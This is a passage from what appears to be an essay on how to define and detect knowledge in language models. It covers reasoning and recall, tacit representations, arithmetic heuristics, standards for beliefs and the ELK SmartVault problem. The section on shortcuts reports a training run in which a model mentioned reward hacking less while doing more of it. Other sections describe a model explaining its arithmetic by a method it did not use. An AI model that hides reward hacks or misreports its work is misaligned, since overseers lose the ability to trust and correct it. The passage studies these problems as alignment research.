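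Reasoning helped all three models. Its advantage often grew as the models got more attempts, and in some conditions reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions a model could answer. If reasoning had only made already likely answers more likely, the advantage should have shrunk with more attempts. In the set of 1,000 questions that came with complexity labels, the roughly 10% labelled complex did not clearly benefit more than the simple ones. With so few complex questions, a moderate difference is still possible, but breaking a question into steps is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

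Extra computation explains part of the benefit of reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to match its length. Although this text contains no information, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the benefit didn't come just from switching the model into its reasoning mode. On one set of questions, performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens (pieces of text) of filler and then declined, and filler never fully matched real reasoning.

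The rest of the gain seems to come from related facts that the model recalls while reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts from the model's reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit, while meaningless text of similar length helped much less. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly but could when given a list of the earlier ones.

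Recalling related facts can also lead a model to a wrong answer if some of those facts are false. On one set of questions, 41% of the answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26% when at least one was false. On the other set, the figures were 71% and 32%. Part of this difference may arise because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers, but some of it remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

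Models can also get better at recalling the facts they store. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling reasoning models to think step by step slightly improved their recall, by about one percentage point for GPT-OSS-20B on each of two sets of trivia questions. The instruction did not help with mathematics, which suggests that the models already reasoned about as well as they could on mathematics problems, but not when recalling facts. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, improved recall further. Whether a fact counts as retrievable therefore depends partly on how much practice the model has had at retrieving facts.

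The need for more computation thus doesn't prove that a model could only derive a fact. In the Nepalese example, a model might store "Birendra was the tenth king" and need the list as a reminder, or it might store only who succeeded whom and derive the answer by counting. Its answer and reasoning could look identical in both cases.

Calderon and colleagues' test for encoding helps somewhat in telling whether reasoning retrieves facts or infers them. In models designed to reason, written reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of those it had not encoded, as we would expect if reasoning mostly retrieves stored facts. They acknowledge that inference could produce part of the same pattern, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts from which it could infer it. But each fact they tested came from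 a single sentence and needed no chain of steps, so retrieval is the simpler explanation.

We can be surer with invented facts. For the 243 test couples, Balesni and colleagues' training data included each couple's marriage and, separately, one partner's birthplace, but never linked the other partner to that city. The models therefore had no stored answer to the two-hop question that written reasoning could have helped them find. This makes the unjoined pair easier to classify than the king of Nepal example. If a model's training data didn't include the fact that Anna's office would close, and the model gives that conclusion only after writing that she works in Lyon, it has derived the conclusion. But an overseer can rarely be sure what was left out of the training data when a model was trained on much of the internet.

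### How far an implanted fact spreads

Researchers can also implant a fact in a model and see which of its other answers change. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examines how deeply language models believe such facts. A model that repeats an implanted fact but never applies it to questions that depend on it would seem to believe it only shallowly. The model that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome passed part of this test, since its travel advice changed to match.

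Balesni and colleagues ran a version of the test with 17 sets of implanted facts. In one set, they taught Llama 3 8B the favourite programming languages of fictional people, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's was Scala. The model had already learned about Scala in its original training. They then asked two-hop questions, such as when her favourite language first appeared. Across all the sets, the model recalled more than 99% of the implanted facts and answered about 65% of questions about the real things they referred to. Without writing out its reasoning, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions. Even if it had combined the facts perfectly, it would have answered only about 65%, because it often lacked the second fact. It therefore answered roughly a third as many two-hop questions as it could have.

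That is far better than the chance-level result with two invented facts, and Balesni and colleagues could not explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests an explanation. Their network could start from a fact it had seen only on its own, as long as it had been trained to use the other fact as a second step. Llama 3 8B's training presumably included many texts that required getting from a description of Scala to a fact about the language, but it had no such training with the invented birthplaces.

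If this is right, which inferences a model draws from an implanted fact should depend on the fact's place in the chain. A model that has just learned that a new employee works in Lyon could apply what it already knows about the Lyon office to that employee. If it instead learns that the Lyon office will close, it might not apply this to employees it already knew about, at least until it writes down where they work.

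## Knowledge spread across many heuristics

When researchers implant a fact in a model, they know exactly which sentence they taught it, but much of what a model seems to know doesn't correspond to any one sentence it was taught. Language models add numbers correctly although nobody programmed a rule of addition into them, and a chess program can follow a policy that appears nowhere in its code. Such a system may contain the rule in some form, or it may have only a collection of heuristics (rules of limited scope) that happen to give the same answers as the rule.

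### The queen that comes out too early

Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program complain that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helped to predict the rival's play, because an opponent could usually count on chasing its queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program explicitly represented such a policy. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes several quite different programs that would earn the same complaint:

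- One has a rule to bring out its highest-rated piece in certain circumstances. These usually arise early, when that piece is the queen. Nobody would find the goal "bring out the queen" in the code, but the program writes it into its memory during each game.
- Another considers its pieces from the lowest-rated to the highest and stops at the first acceptable move. Its standard for an acceptable move rewards aggression, which is hard to achieve in the opening, so it rejects the other pieces and reaches the queen too soon.
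- A third uses weak tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect the program's knights.
- A fourth contains an instruction to move the queen early, which it carries out without ever representing the policy as something it could reason about.

Cummins finds the program that writes the goal into memory uninteresting, because it represents the goal explicitly. It is still a useful warning for people who study neural networks, because an overseer who searched only the weights would miss a goal that the network forms in its activations. When weak tactics bring the queen out, much of the cause lies outside the program, and Cummins even says that getting the queen out is the opponent's goal. He compares this case to directions that tell a visitor to count turns and look for a parked car to find a house. Nobody could work out the address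 from the directions alone, and if the car moves, the visitor may end up at the bus depot.

*Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) summarises the three types of representation that Dennett distinguished in *Styles of Mental Representation*. Explicit representations are stored items that a system can interpret and use. The system implicitly represents whatever follows logically from those items, such as the closure of Anna's office. A pocket calculator represents arithmetic tacitly. It answers "4" to "2 + 2" without looking up any rule, because engineers designed its circuits to behave as arithmetic requires. The queen policy does not follow from any statement in the program, so if the program represents it at all, it does so tacitly.

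Some knowledge probably has to be tacit. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, considers how a network determines where a knight can move. The network may represent the board internally, but it still has to get from that representation to a legal move. It could look up a stored rule, but something would then have to apply the rule. At some point, the network must have parts that produce the right result without looking up another rule. The essay also discusses AlphaZero, a chess system that searches through possible continuations. If AlphaZero chooses a move because of a search 200 moves deep, the reason may not be recorded in any one part of the system.

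Spitzer argues that a tacit representation can be a real representation, though this isn't obvious. He uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's requirement that a state must carry information about something and have the function of doing so. Engineers gave the calculator's circuits that function. Evolution gave a similar one to the hearing of female crickets, which is tuned to the song of males of their species and steers them towards it without a map of the surroundings. The queen policy seems to fail this test, because in most of Cummins's programs it is a side effect that nobody wanted. Trained networks resemble the cricket more than the chess program, since training tends to keep whatever improves performance. A rule would pass Dretske's test if a network follows it because doing so reduced errors, but not if the network follows it by accident.

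### A common cause

A calculator that looked up every sum in a table would give the same right answers as one with adding circuits. To say that only the adding circuits embody the rule, we need a test based on more than the answers.

In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed an account of what it is to tacitly know one theory of a language rather than another. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates (words such as "is bald"), which form a hundred sentences. One theory of the language lists the meaning of each sentence separately. Another gives the meaning of each of the twenty words and a rule for combining them. Both theories give the same meanings for all hundred sentences, so we can't tell which one a speaker tacitly knows from what they take the sentences to mean. For Evans, a speaker tacitly knows the word-by-word theory if they have a separate disposition for each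 word. Wright (1986) explains that, on this view, the right theory depends on the causal structure of the physical states, presumably in the brain, that make up these dispositions. Martin Davies developed the idea in 1987. On his version, if a theory uses one statement about a name to derive the meanings of ten sentences, a speaker who tacitly knows that theory must have a single state that helps cause their understanding of all ten.

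To see what the test measures, suppose a shop sells 1,000 products, charges 20% sales tax and has two tills. One, the table till, stores the 1,000 final prices. The other, the circuit till, stores the prices before tax and has one circuit that multiplies each by 1.2. Neither till contains a statement that the tax rate is 20%, and no customer could tell them apart.

The two tills could be told apart by how they fail. If one entry in the table till fails, only one of the 1,000 prices is wrong, whereas if the circuit fails, all of them are.

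Retraining would too, though less cleanly. A lamp costs €50 before tax, so both tills charge €60. The tax rate then rises to 22%, and the shop corrects the lamp's price to €61. In the table till, only the lamp's price changes. An automatic process that adjusts the circuit till might change the multiplier to 1.22, which would correct every price in the shop, or it might raise the lamp's pre-tax price to about €50.83, which would correct only the lamp. After corrections to a dozen unrelated products, changing the multiplier is much simpler than changing each pre-tax price, and if the process does so, the other 988 prices become correct too. The table till still needs a separate correction for each of its 1,000 prices.

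By Evans's and Davies's test, the circuit till tacitly knows the tax rate, while the table till only produces prices consistent with it. To pass the test, a till must have a single component that makes the difference between a rate of 20% and some other rate. A common cause alone is not enough, because every price on the table till also depends on its power supply. A till with ten circuits, one per department and each covering about a hundred products, would be an intermediate case. It would tacitly know the rate for lighting and the rate for food, but would have no component for the shop-wide rate.

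Cummins would object that even the circuit till knows nothing about tax, because carrying out a rule is different from representing it. Cummins says that a chess program with a built-in instruction to move the queen early no more knows that policy than a rubber band knows that it should stretch. The program does represent the positions of the pieces, because it can use them as premises and revise them when the opponent moves, but it can do neither with the instruction. Similarly, the till could not use its multiplier to check whether a supplier had charged the right tax.

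Evans largely accepted this. He denied that speakers use tacit knowledge of a language in reasoning as they use ordinary beliefs, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* notes that people who have such knowledge can rarely, if ever, say what it is. But an overseer can use the common-cause test without settling whether tacit knowledge is really knowledge. An engineer who opened the circuit till could find the multiplier and read the tax rate from it, whereas the table till has no such component. The program with the instruction to move its queen also has such a component. In the program that considers its pieces in order, a single setting also causes all the early queen moves, but it controls aggression, and nobody who examined it alone would connect it with the queen.

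### How language models do arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models produce correct answers to arithmetic problems, focusing on Llama 3 8B. They used short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and kept only those the model solved. To find which parts of the model mattered, they replaced one part's activations with those from a different problem and measured how far the model's probabilities shifted towards that problem's answer. The parts they identified accounted for about 96% of the model's performance. In the middle and late layers, which produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough.

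Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one pattern that a person could recognise. One neuron was highly active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made all the answers in that range more likely. Others responded to features such as whether the first number was even. Each neuron contributed only a little to the answer 158, but together they made it the most likely one.

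They then switched off all the neurons of one type and tested the model on problems that fitted the type's pattern and problems that didn't. Average accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the problems that fitted, and generally by less on the others. The till with separate circuits for its departments would fail in roughly the same way. No single type was essential to every problem, as a general subtraction component would be, but the model wasn't using a table of memorised answers either. One neuron contributes to answers across the range from 150 to 180, which covers about 26,000 subtractions of whole numbers up to 1,000. By the common-cause test, the model tacitly knows many partial rules of arithmetic, but there is no sign that it knows the general one.

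The model's mistakes fit this description. On average, the problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons than those it got right, but the neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer, too little for the model to produce it. The heuristics did not replace a better method during training either. Pythia 6.9B's developers published versions from many stages of its training, and the earliest one that was good at arithmetic already depended on the heuristics.

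Nikankin and colleagues point out that they chose the patterns themselves, so they may have imposed human categories on the neurons. The models they studied also read each number up to some limit as a single unit of text. A model that reads digits separately might learn something closer to the digit-by-digit methods that children learn at school.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar combination of partial methods in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the total and another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. The component for sums of 6 and 9 contributed to many answers, including some in text that contained no explicit sum, such as a citation whose year depended on adding the journal's volume number to its founding year.

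When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But the researchers found no sign that it had used this method to add 36 and 59. Most likely, the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations and learned to do addition separately. An overseer who relied on the model's account would think it had used one general method when it had used two narrower ones.

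### Othello and the orbits of planets

The interventions on the Othello network showed that it used information about the board, but not how it worked out which pieces were on which squares. Later work by jylin and colleagues (2024), cited by Nikankin and colleagues, found that such a network chooses legal moves using many heuristics. The two findings are compatible, because many local rules could together produce one explicit representation of the board. Nikankin and colleagues add that heuristics could be enough for a board game, but that no heuristic is likely to cover all of arithmetic.

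Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a form of the retraining test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They gave every Othello position a random label, 0 or 1, and retrained networks on a small sample of labelled games. A network that organises games by the position they lead to should give the same label to two move sequences that end in the same position, and should usually be able to label different positions differently. A transformer already trained to predict Othello moves was no better than one trained from scratch at labelling matching positions the same, and was worse at labelling different positions differently. In another test, they retrained a network to output the whole board. The board it produced often had some squares wrong but still had exactly the right set of legal moves. The network seems to have kept as much of the position as it needed to choose a move.

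Their main experiment concerned planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict planetary orbits very accurately from the fact that they are ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force. Newton's law says that the force F between two bodies depends on their masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r².

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions, until its forecasts were almost perfect. They then retrained it to output the force on each planet. If the network contained something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest badly. They also retrained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different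 formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance. When they repeated this with a model that had direct access to the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had separate heuristics for separate tasks. The experiment is good evidence that the transformer had no component for force that it could easily reuse, but weaker evidence about what it had instead. A program that searches for formulas will return one even if the predictions follow no simple formula, so five formulas need not correspond to five rules inside the transformer.

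Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, offer another explanation. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, and the network started with no information about which intervals were next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned only a rough map of space, and argue that a network without accurate distances cannot work out gravity. They gave their own networks exact coordinates for a single planet going round a fixed sun, and added small errors to the past positions during training so that the networks learned to correct for their own mistakes. Then they varied how many past positions a network could use. They tested how well a linear formula could recover various quantities from its activations, with a score of 1 for a perfect fit:

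| Past positions available | Force on the planet | Size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Networks that could use only the latest two positions encoded the force, as Newton's method requires. Networks that could use a long history of positions encoded the ellipse, as Kepler's method requires, and forecast more accurately. So training for accuracy may not lead a network towards the deeper law, and a network in which we fail to find Newton's law may have a different compact rule rather than only a jumble of heuristics.

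These results show less than the Othello interventions did about whether the model uses the information it encodes, because Liu and colleagues did not alter the encoded force to see whether the forecasts changed. Their sun also always had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position and was easier to recover than in the experiment with many different solar systems. They acknowledge that researchers can find a law with this method only if they already know which quantities to look for.

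The SmartVault's predictor might forecast camera images using either sort of knowledge. It could have one component that represents whether the camera has been tampered with and affects every forecast that depends on this. Or it could have thousands of heuristics about cables, reflections and image noise that together predict the doctored image, though none of them is about tampering. The accuracy of the forecast would not show which of these the predictor has.

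### Many neurons and many rules

People use "distributed" both for a concept that many neurons encode jointly and for a principle that a system follows only through many separate rules. Either can occur without the other. A network could encode the tax rate as a pattern across a thousand neurons, none meaningful alone, and that single pattern could still determine every price. Most of the arithmetic neurons in Llama 3 8B are easy to interpret one at a time, but none of them represents addition.

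Reading a network's concepts is therefore a separate problem from finding its principles. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by encoding them as overlapping patterns, and a single neuron may then mix unrelated concepts. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the most important arithmetic neurons to a recognisable pattern, so they had little trouble with such mixing. But even a correct label for every neuron would not give an overseer the principle that the neurons jointly follow.

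*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* makes a similar point about a proposed safety strategy of listing everything a network represents and checking each item. The list would be complete only if the network represented everything explicitly. A bacterium behaves as if its goal were to leave many descendants, but an inventory of its parts would not include that goal.

The tools that produce such lists can also hide a shared component. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, and describes any coloured shape by combining one of each. An accurate list would have six entries. A tool with room for more entries may produce nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle". An overseer who read this list would wrongly think the network had a table of coloured shapes. The overseer could find the mistake by damaging the network's representation of red and checking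 whether all three red shapes were affected.

### Intuitions with nothing behind them but a track record

Paul Christiano points out that people, too, rely on judgements they can give few reasons for. Someone may be confident that Alice dislikes them, that a piece of code will be hard to maintain, or that one tower of cards is steadier than another. If asked why, they may be able to say only that the judgement comes from many intuitions, built up over a long time, that have usually been right. Scientific theories may also be supported by little except successful predictions, but they are usually simple enough to write down. Christiano worries more about models with such intuitions, because nobody can examine the claims behind them.

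Suppose a model uses thousands of heuristics, like those for arithmetic, to judge that one tower of cards will outlast another. A reporter could give the judgement and how often similar ones had been correct. With some experiments on the model, it could add that a wider base would have changed the judgement. It could also list the heuristics, and the list might be accurate, but no person could do much with it, except perhaps with a great deal of help from other AI systems. The reporter could not truthfully give a general principle behind the judgement, because the model didn't use one. If the overseer demands a principle anyway, training may well produce a reporter that supplies a plausible one, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described carrying the 1.

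In such a case, the judgement and its track record may be all an honest reporter can usefully offer. That could be enough for towers of cards, since anyone can wait and see which one falls. But a track record covers only questions whose answers someone eventually checked. The SmartVault's predictor could have an excellent record of forecasting camera images but no record of judging whether the diamond was still there when the camera had been altered to show it.

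## Defining knowledge by what the model's behaviour depends on

Christiano and colleagues look for knowledge in whatever in the predictor's computation makes its forecasts of camera images accurate. Accurate forecasts don't directly show what the predictor has worked out about the vault. An appendix to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* lists seven features of a situation that together strongly suggest a model knew a better answer than the one it gave.

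### The tampered camera

Suppose the owner asks whether anyone has tampered with the camera, and the reporter says no when the right answer is yes.

Some of the features concern the question, which must be unambiguously about the outside world, and the two answers must be very different. Tampering must also have observable effects that the owner roughly understands. These conditions exclude cases where the owner's own concepts are the problem. The idea of a camera that no longer shows the room is clear enough, but Christiano and colleagues also imagine people who think miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while their AI explains it by viruses. The researchers would not count a wrong answer about miasma as a compelling failure, because the human idea of miasma is too vague for most questions about it to have clear answers.

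The model must also understand everything relevant about how the owner uses words, including in discussions of hypothetical cases. Otherwise a wrong answer might come from a misunderstanding. A model trained only on images of one vault would probably fail this condition, so the list fits broadly capable models better than small ones.

The remaining features concern what the predictor does. Tampering has to matter to its task, and it does, because after a theft a working camera would show an empty pedestal and an altered one might show a diamond. There must also be a feature of the predictor's computation, perhaps a pattern of activations, that is robustly correlated with tampering. And this correlation must cause the predictor to achieve a lower loss. (The loss is a number that measures a model's errors, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it.)

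The causal condition excludes many patterns that merely correlate with tampering. For example, plans that tamper with cameras might tend to be long, so a pattern that recorded a plan's length would correlate with tampering. If the forecast doesn't depend on that pattern, the correlation doesn't lower the loss.

Christiano and colleagues also require the dependence to show on the particular plan in question. The forecast must do much better in the real world than it would have done if the reporter's answer had been right:

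loss(forecast, camera altered) ≪ loss(forecast, camera intact).

The thief takes the diamond in both cases. The altered camera shows a diamond, as the predictor forecast, but an intact camera would have shown an empty pedestal, making the forecast badly wrong. The same internal feature has to be responsible for this difference in accuracy. Otherwise, we might credit a predictor with knowledge when it was right by luck because it forecast a diamond only after wrongly expecting the theft to fail.

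The result is different if the owner asks whether the diamond is still there. If it were, the video would show a diamond whether or not anyone had altered the camera, and the forecast would have been just as accurate. The comparison therefore gives no reason to say that the predictor knows about the theft. It may not know, since a predictor that expects the camera to play old footage doesn't need to work out what happens in the room. This gap probably does the owner little harm because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, an owner who learns that the video doesn't show the real room can reject the plan without understanding anything else about it.

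They do not claim that the seven features are necessary for knowledge or that they guarantee it, and they don't know how to test for the features in an arbitrary situation. Someone might describe a case that has all seven and still find it intuitive that the model didn't know, and people would then have to argue about it.

### Christiano's reply to Demski

In a reply to Demski, Christiano wrote that a model knows the value of X when it behaves differently depending on that value in order to obtain a lower loss. We can call this the use criterion. The longer version requires only that the correlation between the model's behaviour and the value of X lowers the loss, so "in order to" need not mean that the model wants a low loss.

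L-knowledge requires only that a short and fast enough program could read the fact off the model's computation, so an easily decoded count of the floor tiles qualifies. The same count doesn't meet the use criterion if the forecast doesn't depend on it. Christiano expected the use criterion to cover strictly less than Demski's level 2. That seems right for the informal idea behind level 2, but not always for the formula. If only a very long program can translate a fact, a low limit on L can exclude it even though the forecast depends on it.

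Demski's level 1, knowing that one knows, overlaps with the use criterion, but each can be met without the other. The person who believes that water consists of tiny demons, but predicts as a chemist would, relies on the chemistry without knowing that they could state it. Conversely, a system might know that it holds a piece of trivia that has never improved its performance.

Christiano admitted that the criterion isn't well defined and said he wanted to fix that. But he thought the borderline cases, where it isn't clear whether the model knows something, could wait while every proposed training method still failed in obvious cases. Once a proposal succeeds in all the obvious cases, people will have to argue about the borderline ones, but he suspected that the progress needed to get there would settle most of the ambiguity. He noted that anyone who argues that the problem is impossible to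 solve can't put off the borderline cases, because those arguments often rely on them.

Demski answered that a solution might follow fairly easily from a good definition, and that he was looking for this kind of solution. Christiano agreed that this was a reason to clarify the definition, and one of his own suggestions is an example of how a definition could help. If knowledge covers only what the predictor uses to lower its loss, then perhaps a reporter never has to be more complex than the part of the predictor that lowers the loss, plus an amount that depends on how complex the human's model of the world is. Christiano hoped this was true but did not prove it. If it is true, it would limit the worst case in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, where translating the predictor's concepts is harder than predicting.

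### Changing a state and watching the output

Researchers can test for dependence by intervening on a network, as they did with the Othello player. To test the predictor, they would look for a pattern of activations that differs between plans that tamper with the camera and plans that don't. They would then take a plan in which a thief removes the diamond and alters the camera, overwrite the pattern with the values it has when the camera is intact, and let the rest of the computation run. If the predictor uses the pattern as information about tampering, its forecast should change from a diamond to an empty pedestal. A blurred image would show only that the pattern affects the forecast in some way. They could also compare both forecasts with the real footage to see whether the original pattern had lowered the loss.

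Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, note that language models suit this kind of test better than people do, because researchers can alter a single internal state precisely and can start each trial with the model in the same condition, with no memory of the previous trial.

A negative result is hard to interpret, however, because the predictor may hold the same information in two places, so that overwriting one leaves the forecast unchanged. Overwriting one pattern can also put the network into a combination of states that it never reaches by itself, so even a positive result may reveal little about how the network normally works.

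The test also can't establish what the pattern represents. If every tampering plan the researchers try involves cutting a cable, a pattern that represents cut cables will pass as easily as one that represents tampering. To tell the two apart, they need plans that involve other kinds of tampering, and they must first recognise those plans as tampering.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

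Herrmann and Levinstein base their standard of use on the ordinary idea that beliefs guide action. By this standard, a language model should distinguish true claims from false ones internally and rely partly on that distinction when it chooses its output. Some critics object that a language model can't know anything because it only predicts text. Herrmann and Levinstein think this objection confuses what training rewards with how the model succeeds. Evolution selected for reproduction, and people came to track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce.

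Accuracy requires the state to match the truth on questions where we know the answers and expect the model to know them too. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. But a state can match the truth on a set of test questions without representing truth. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes that classified statements as true or false from a model's activations, with high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the statements included no negations, such as "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences.

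Coherence requires that the verdict read from the state stay the same when a sentence is rephrased, and that verdicts on different sentences be logically consistent. If the model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France. Researchers can check this without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent model should be confident that it is one or the other.

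Coherence alone is also too weak a test, because a state that tracks what most Westerners believe could pass it. Similarly, in the SmartVault, a state that tracks what the owner would conclude from the video could be accurate on every easy scene and coherent everywhere, yet still represent the stolen diamond as safe. Requiring that the predictor use the state helps here, because forecasting the footage need not depend on what the owner would conclude from it. This helps less if the owner also appears on camera, because the owner's opinions then affect the footage.

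Uniformity requires the same state, read in the same way, to represent truth in every domain, but the use criterion does not require this. A predictor might detect cut cables with one pattern and a photograph taped over the lens with another, and both patterns might improve its forecasts. Under the use criterion, the predictor could know about the tampering in both cases. But it would have no uniform representation of tampering, and a probe trained on cut cables would miss the photograph.

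Herrmann and Levinstein want their standards to identify states that are useful to people interpreting the model, so the standards would exclude a state that functions as a belief but that nobody can measure or interpret. That is reasonable for a science of measuring beliefs, but an overseer worried about concealed information needs a broader definition, because a model can act on a state that nobody knows how to read.

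### Shortcuts that the reasoning leaves out

One reason to look for beliefs inside a model is that its explanations may not match what it does. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job applicants. Race or gender affects its recommendations, but the model gives different reasons for them.

Google has since measured a gap of this kind. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacks, ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), adds that this was a small run and not part of any production model. Over the course of training, the model wrote less about reward hacking,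 but its solutions showed more signs of it:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about reward hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run, the model's rate of mentioning reward hacking stayed about the same once its reasoning was hidden from the training process. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop in the first run. An overseer counting mentions in that first run would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half while it was growing. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

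The use criterion doesn't depend on what the model writes about its behaviour. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and submits one that recognises the lists in the test and prints the expected results. If we change the lists and the model changes its program to match, its behaviour depends on the test's contents, and that dependence raises its score. So it knows what is in the test, even if its reasoning describes an ordinary sorting method. It may not know that it is cheating, which is a separate fact. Google's figures likewise establish that the model increasingly did things it did not mention, but not that it knew they were shortcuts. Training could have produced some of those solutions as a habit, without the activations representing them as shortcuts.

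### Idle information, proxies and mathematics

Suppose the first camera image shows a thief's face reflected in the glass of the display case. The predictor's early activations carry enough detail to identify the thief, but the forecast would be the same whoever it was. On the use criterion, the predictor doesn't know the thief's identity, so a reporter that leaves it out has omitted nothing the predictor knows, even though the owner would probably want to be told. The criterion excludes the thief's identity for the same reason it excludes the floor tiles, because it doesn't distinguish unused information that is useless from unused information that matters to somebody.

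Whether information is idle also depends on which inputs we consider. While a language model is suggesting a recipe, its output doesn't depend on the capital of France, but it would if the user asked about France next. If we apply the criterion to one input at a time, the model doesn't know the capital while it is suggesting the recipe. If we apply it to every possible input, the thief's face may count as known after all, because the forecast might depend on it in a scene with a burglar who always cuts the power. Christiano and colleagues avoid this difficulty by considering one question about one plan, which works better for the SmartVault than for stored facts.

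If a predictor relies on a crude proxy for tampering, such as the presence of a ladder, it is also unclear whether it knows about tampering or only about ladders. Suppose that in its training data, nearly every plan that tampered with the camera put a ladder underneath it. The predictor learned to forecast unchanging footage whenever it detected a ladder, and this lowered its loss. Its behaviour therefore depends on a state that is correlated with tampering, and the correlation improves its forecasts.

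The answer depends on what "robustly" means. When an electrician climbs a ladder to change a light bulb, the predictor will wrongly forecast a still image. When someone tampers with the camera from the roof, the predictor will miss the tampering. If such cases are rare, the correlation is strong in the situations the predictor encounters, but it fails as soon as someone varies them. The criterion doesn't specify how much variation the correlation has to hold under. It can't require that the correlation never fail, because then nobody who relied on evidence would know anything. The practical danger for an overseer is that ladders and tampering may stop occurring together only in plans more complicated than any people have checked.

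The comparison with a world where the reporter's answer is right is hard to make for mathematical facts. Suppose a model correctly treats 391 as composite while solving a problem, but tells the overseer that 391 is prime. The comparison requires asking how well the model would have done if 391 had been prime, but 391 could not have been prime. We could describe such a world using the impossible worlds that Halpern and Pucella use to describe ignorance, but the description would not determine how many errors the model would make in it.

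We could change the number instead. If the model treats 391 as composite and 389 as prime, and classifies many other numbers correctly too, its behaviour depends on whether a number is prime. But the result depends on which numbers we test, since a model that only checked the last digit would do well on some sets and badly on others. The test also doesn't work for a single claim such as the Riemann hypothesis, which has no set of similar claims to compare it with.

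Another option is to change the model. If some state represents 391 as composite, we can overwrite that state and see whether the model starts making mistakes. This works for the Riemann hypothesis too, provided that we can find the state. But it shows that the model's behaviour depends on its own estimate, which would be true even if the estimate were wrong. To call the estimate knowledge, we also have to require that it is right, and perhaps that the model didn't simply guess.

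### Whether the usual reason still holds

The owner of the SmartVault may not need a definition of knowledge. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022; ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) proposes examining why the predictor forecasts a diamond. In scenes where people are sure nobody has interfered, it forecasts one because a diamond sits on the pedestal and a working camera records the light it reflects. For a new plan, the owner would ask whether the predictor forecasts a diamond for the same reason.

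In one example, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image normally stays the same because the diamond stays in place, but now it stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and made something that reflects light in the same way. Even an atom-for-atom replica would have a different history, since an unusual disturbance would have removed one stone and left another. If the diamond still appears on camera for the normal reason, it seems plausible to say that nobody has stolen it.

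Put more formally, let f(x) be some property of the model's output on input x, such as the probability it gives to seeing a diamond, and let E[f] be the average of f over a set of trusted examples. For a new input x*, the method asks how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that normally make f vary. In an invented example, the average probability is 0.70, and it is higher for plans that lock the door and lower for plans that leave it open. A new plan gets 0.99. If the locked door and other familiar influences account for only 0.05 of the extra 0.29, something else is producing the rest. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. This method looks for unusual processing, so it could flag a scene that looks entirely normal, and it could pass a strange one that the model handles in the usual way.

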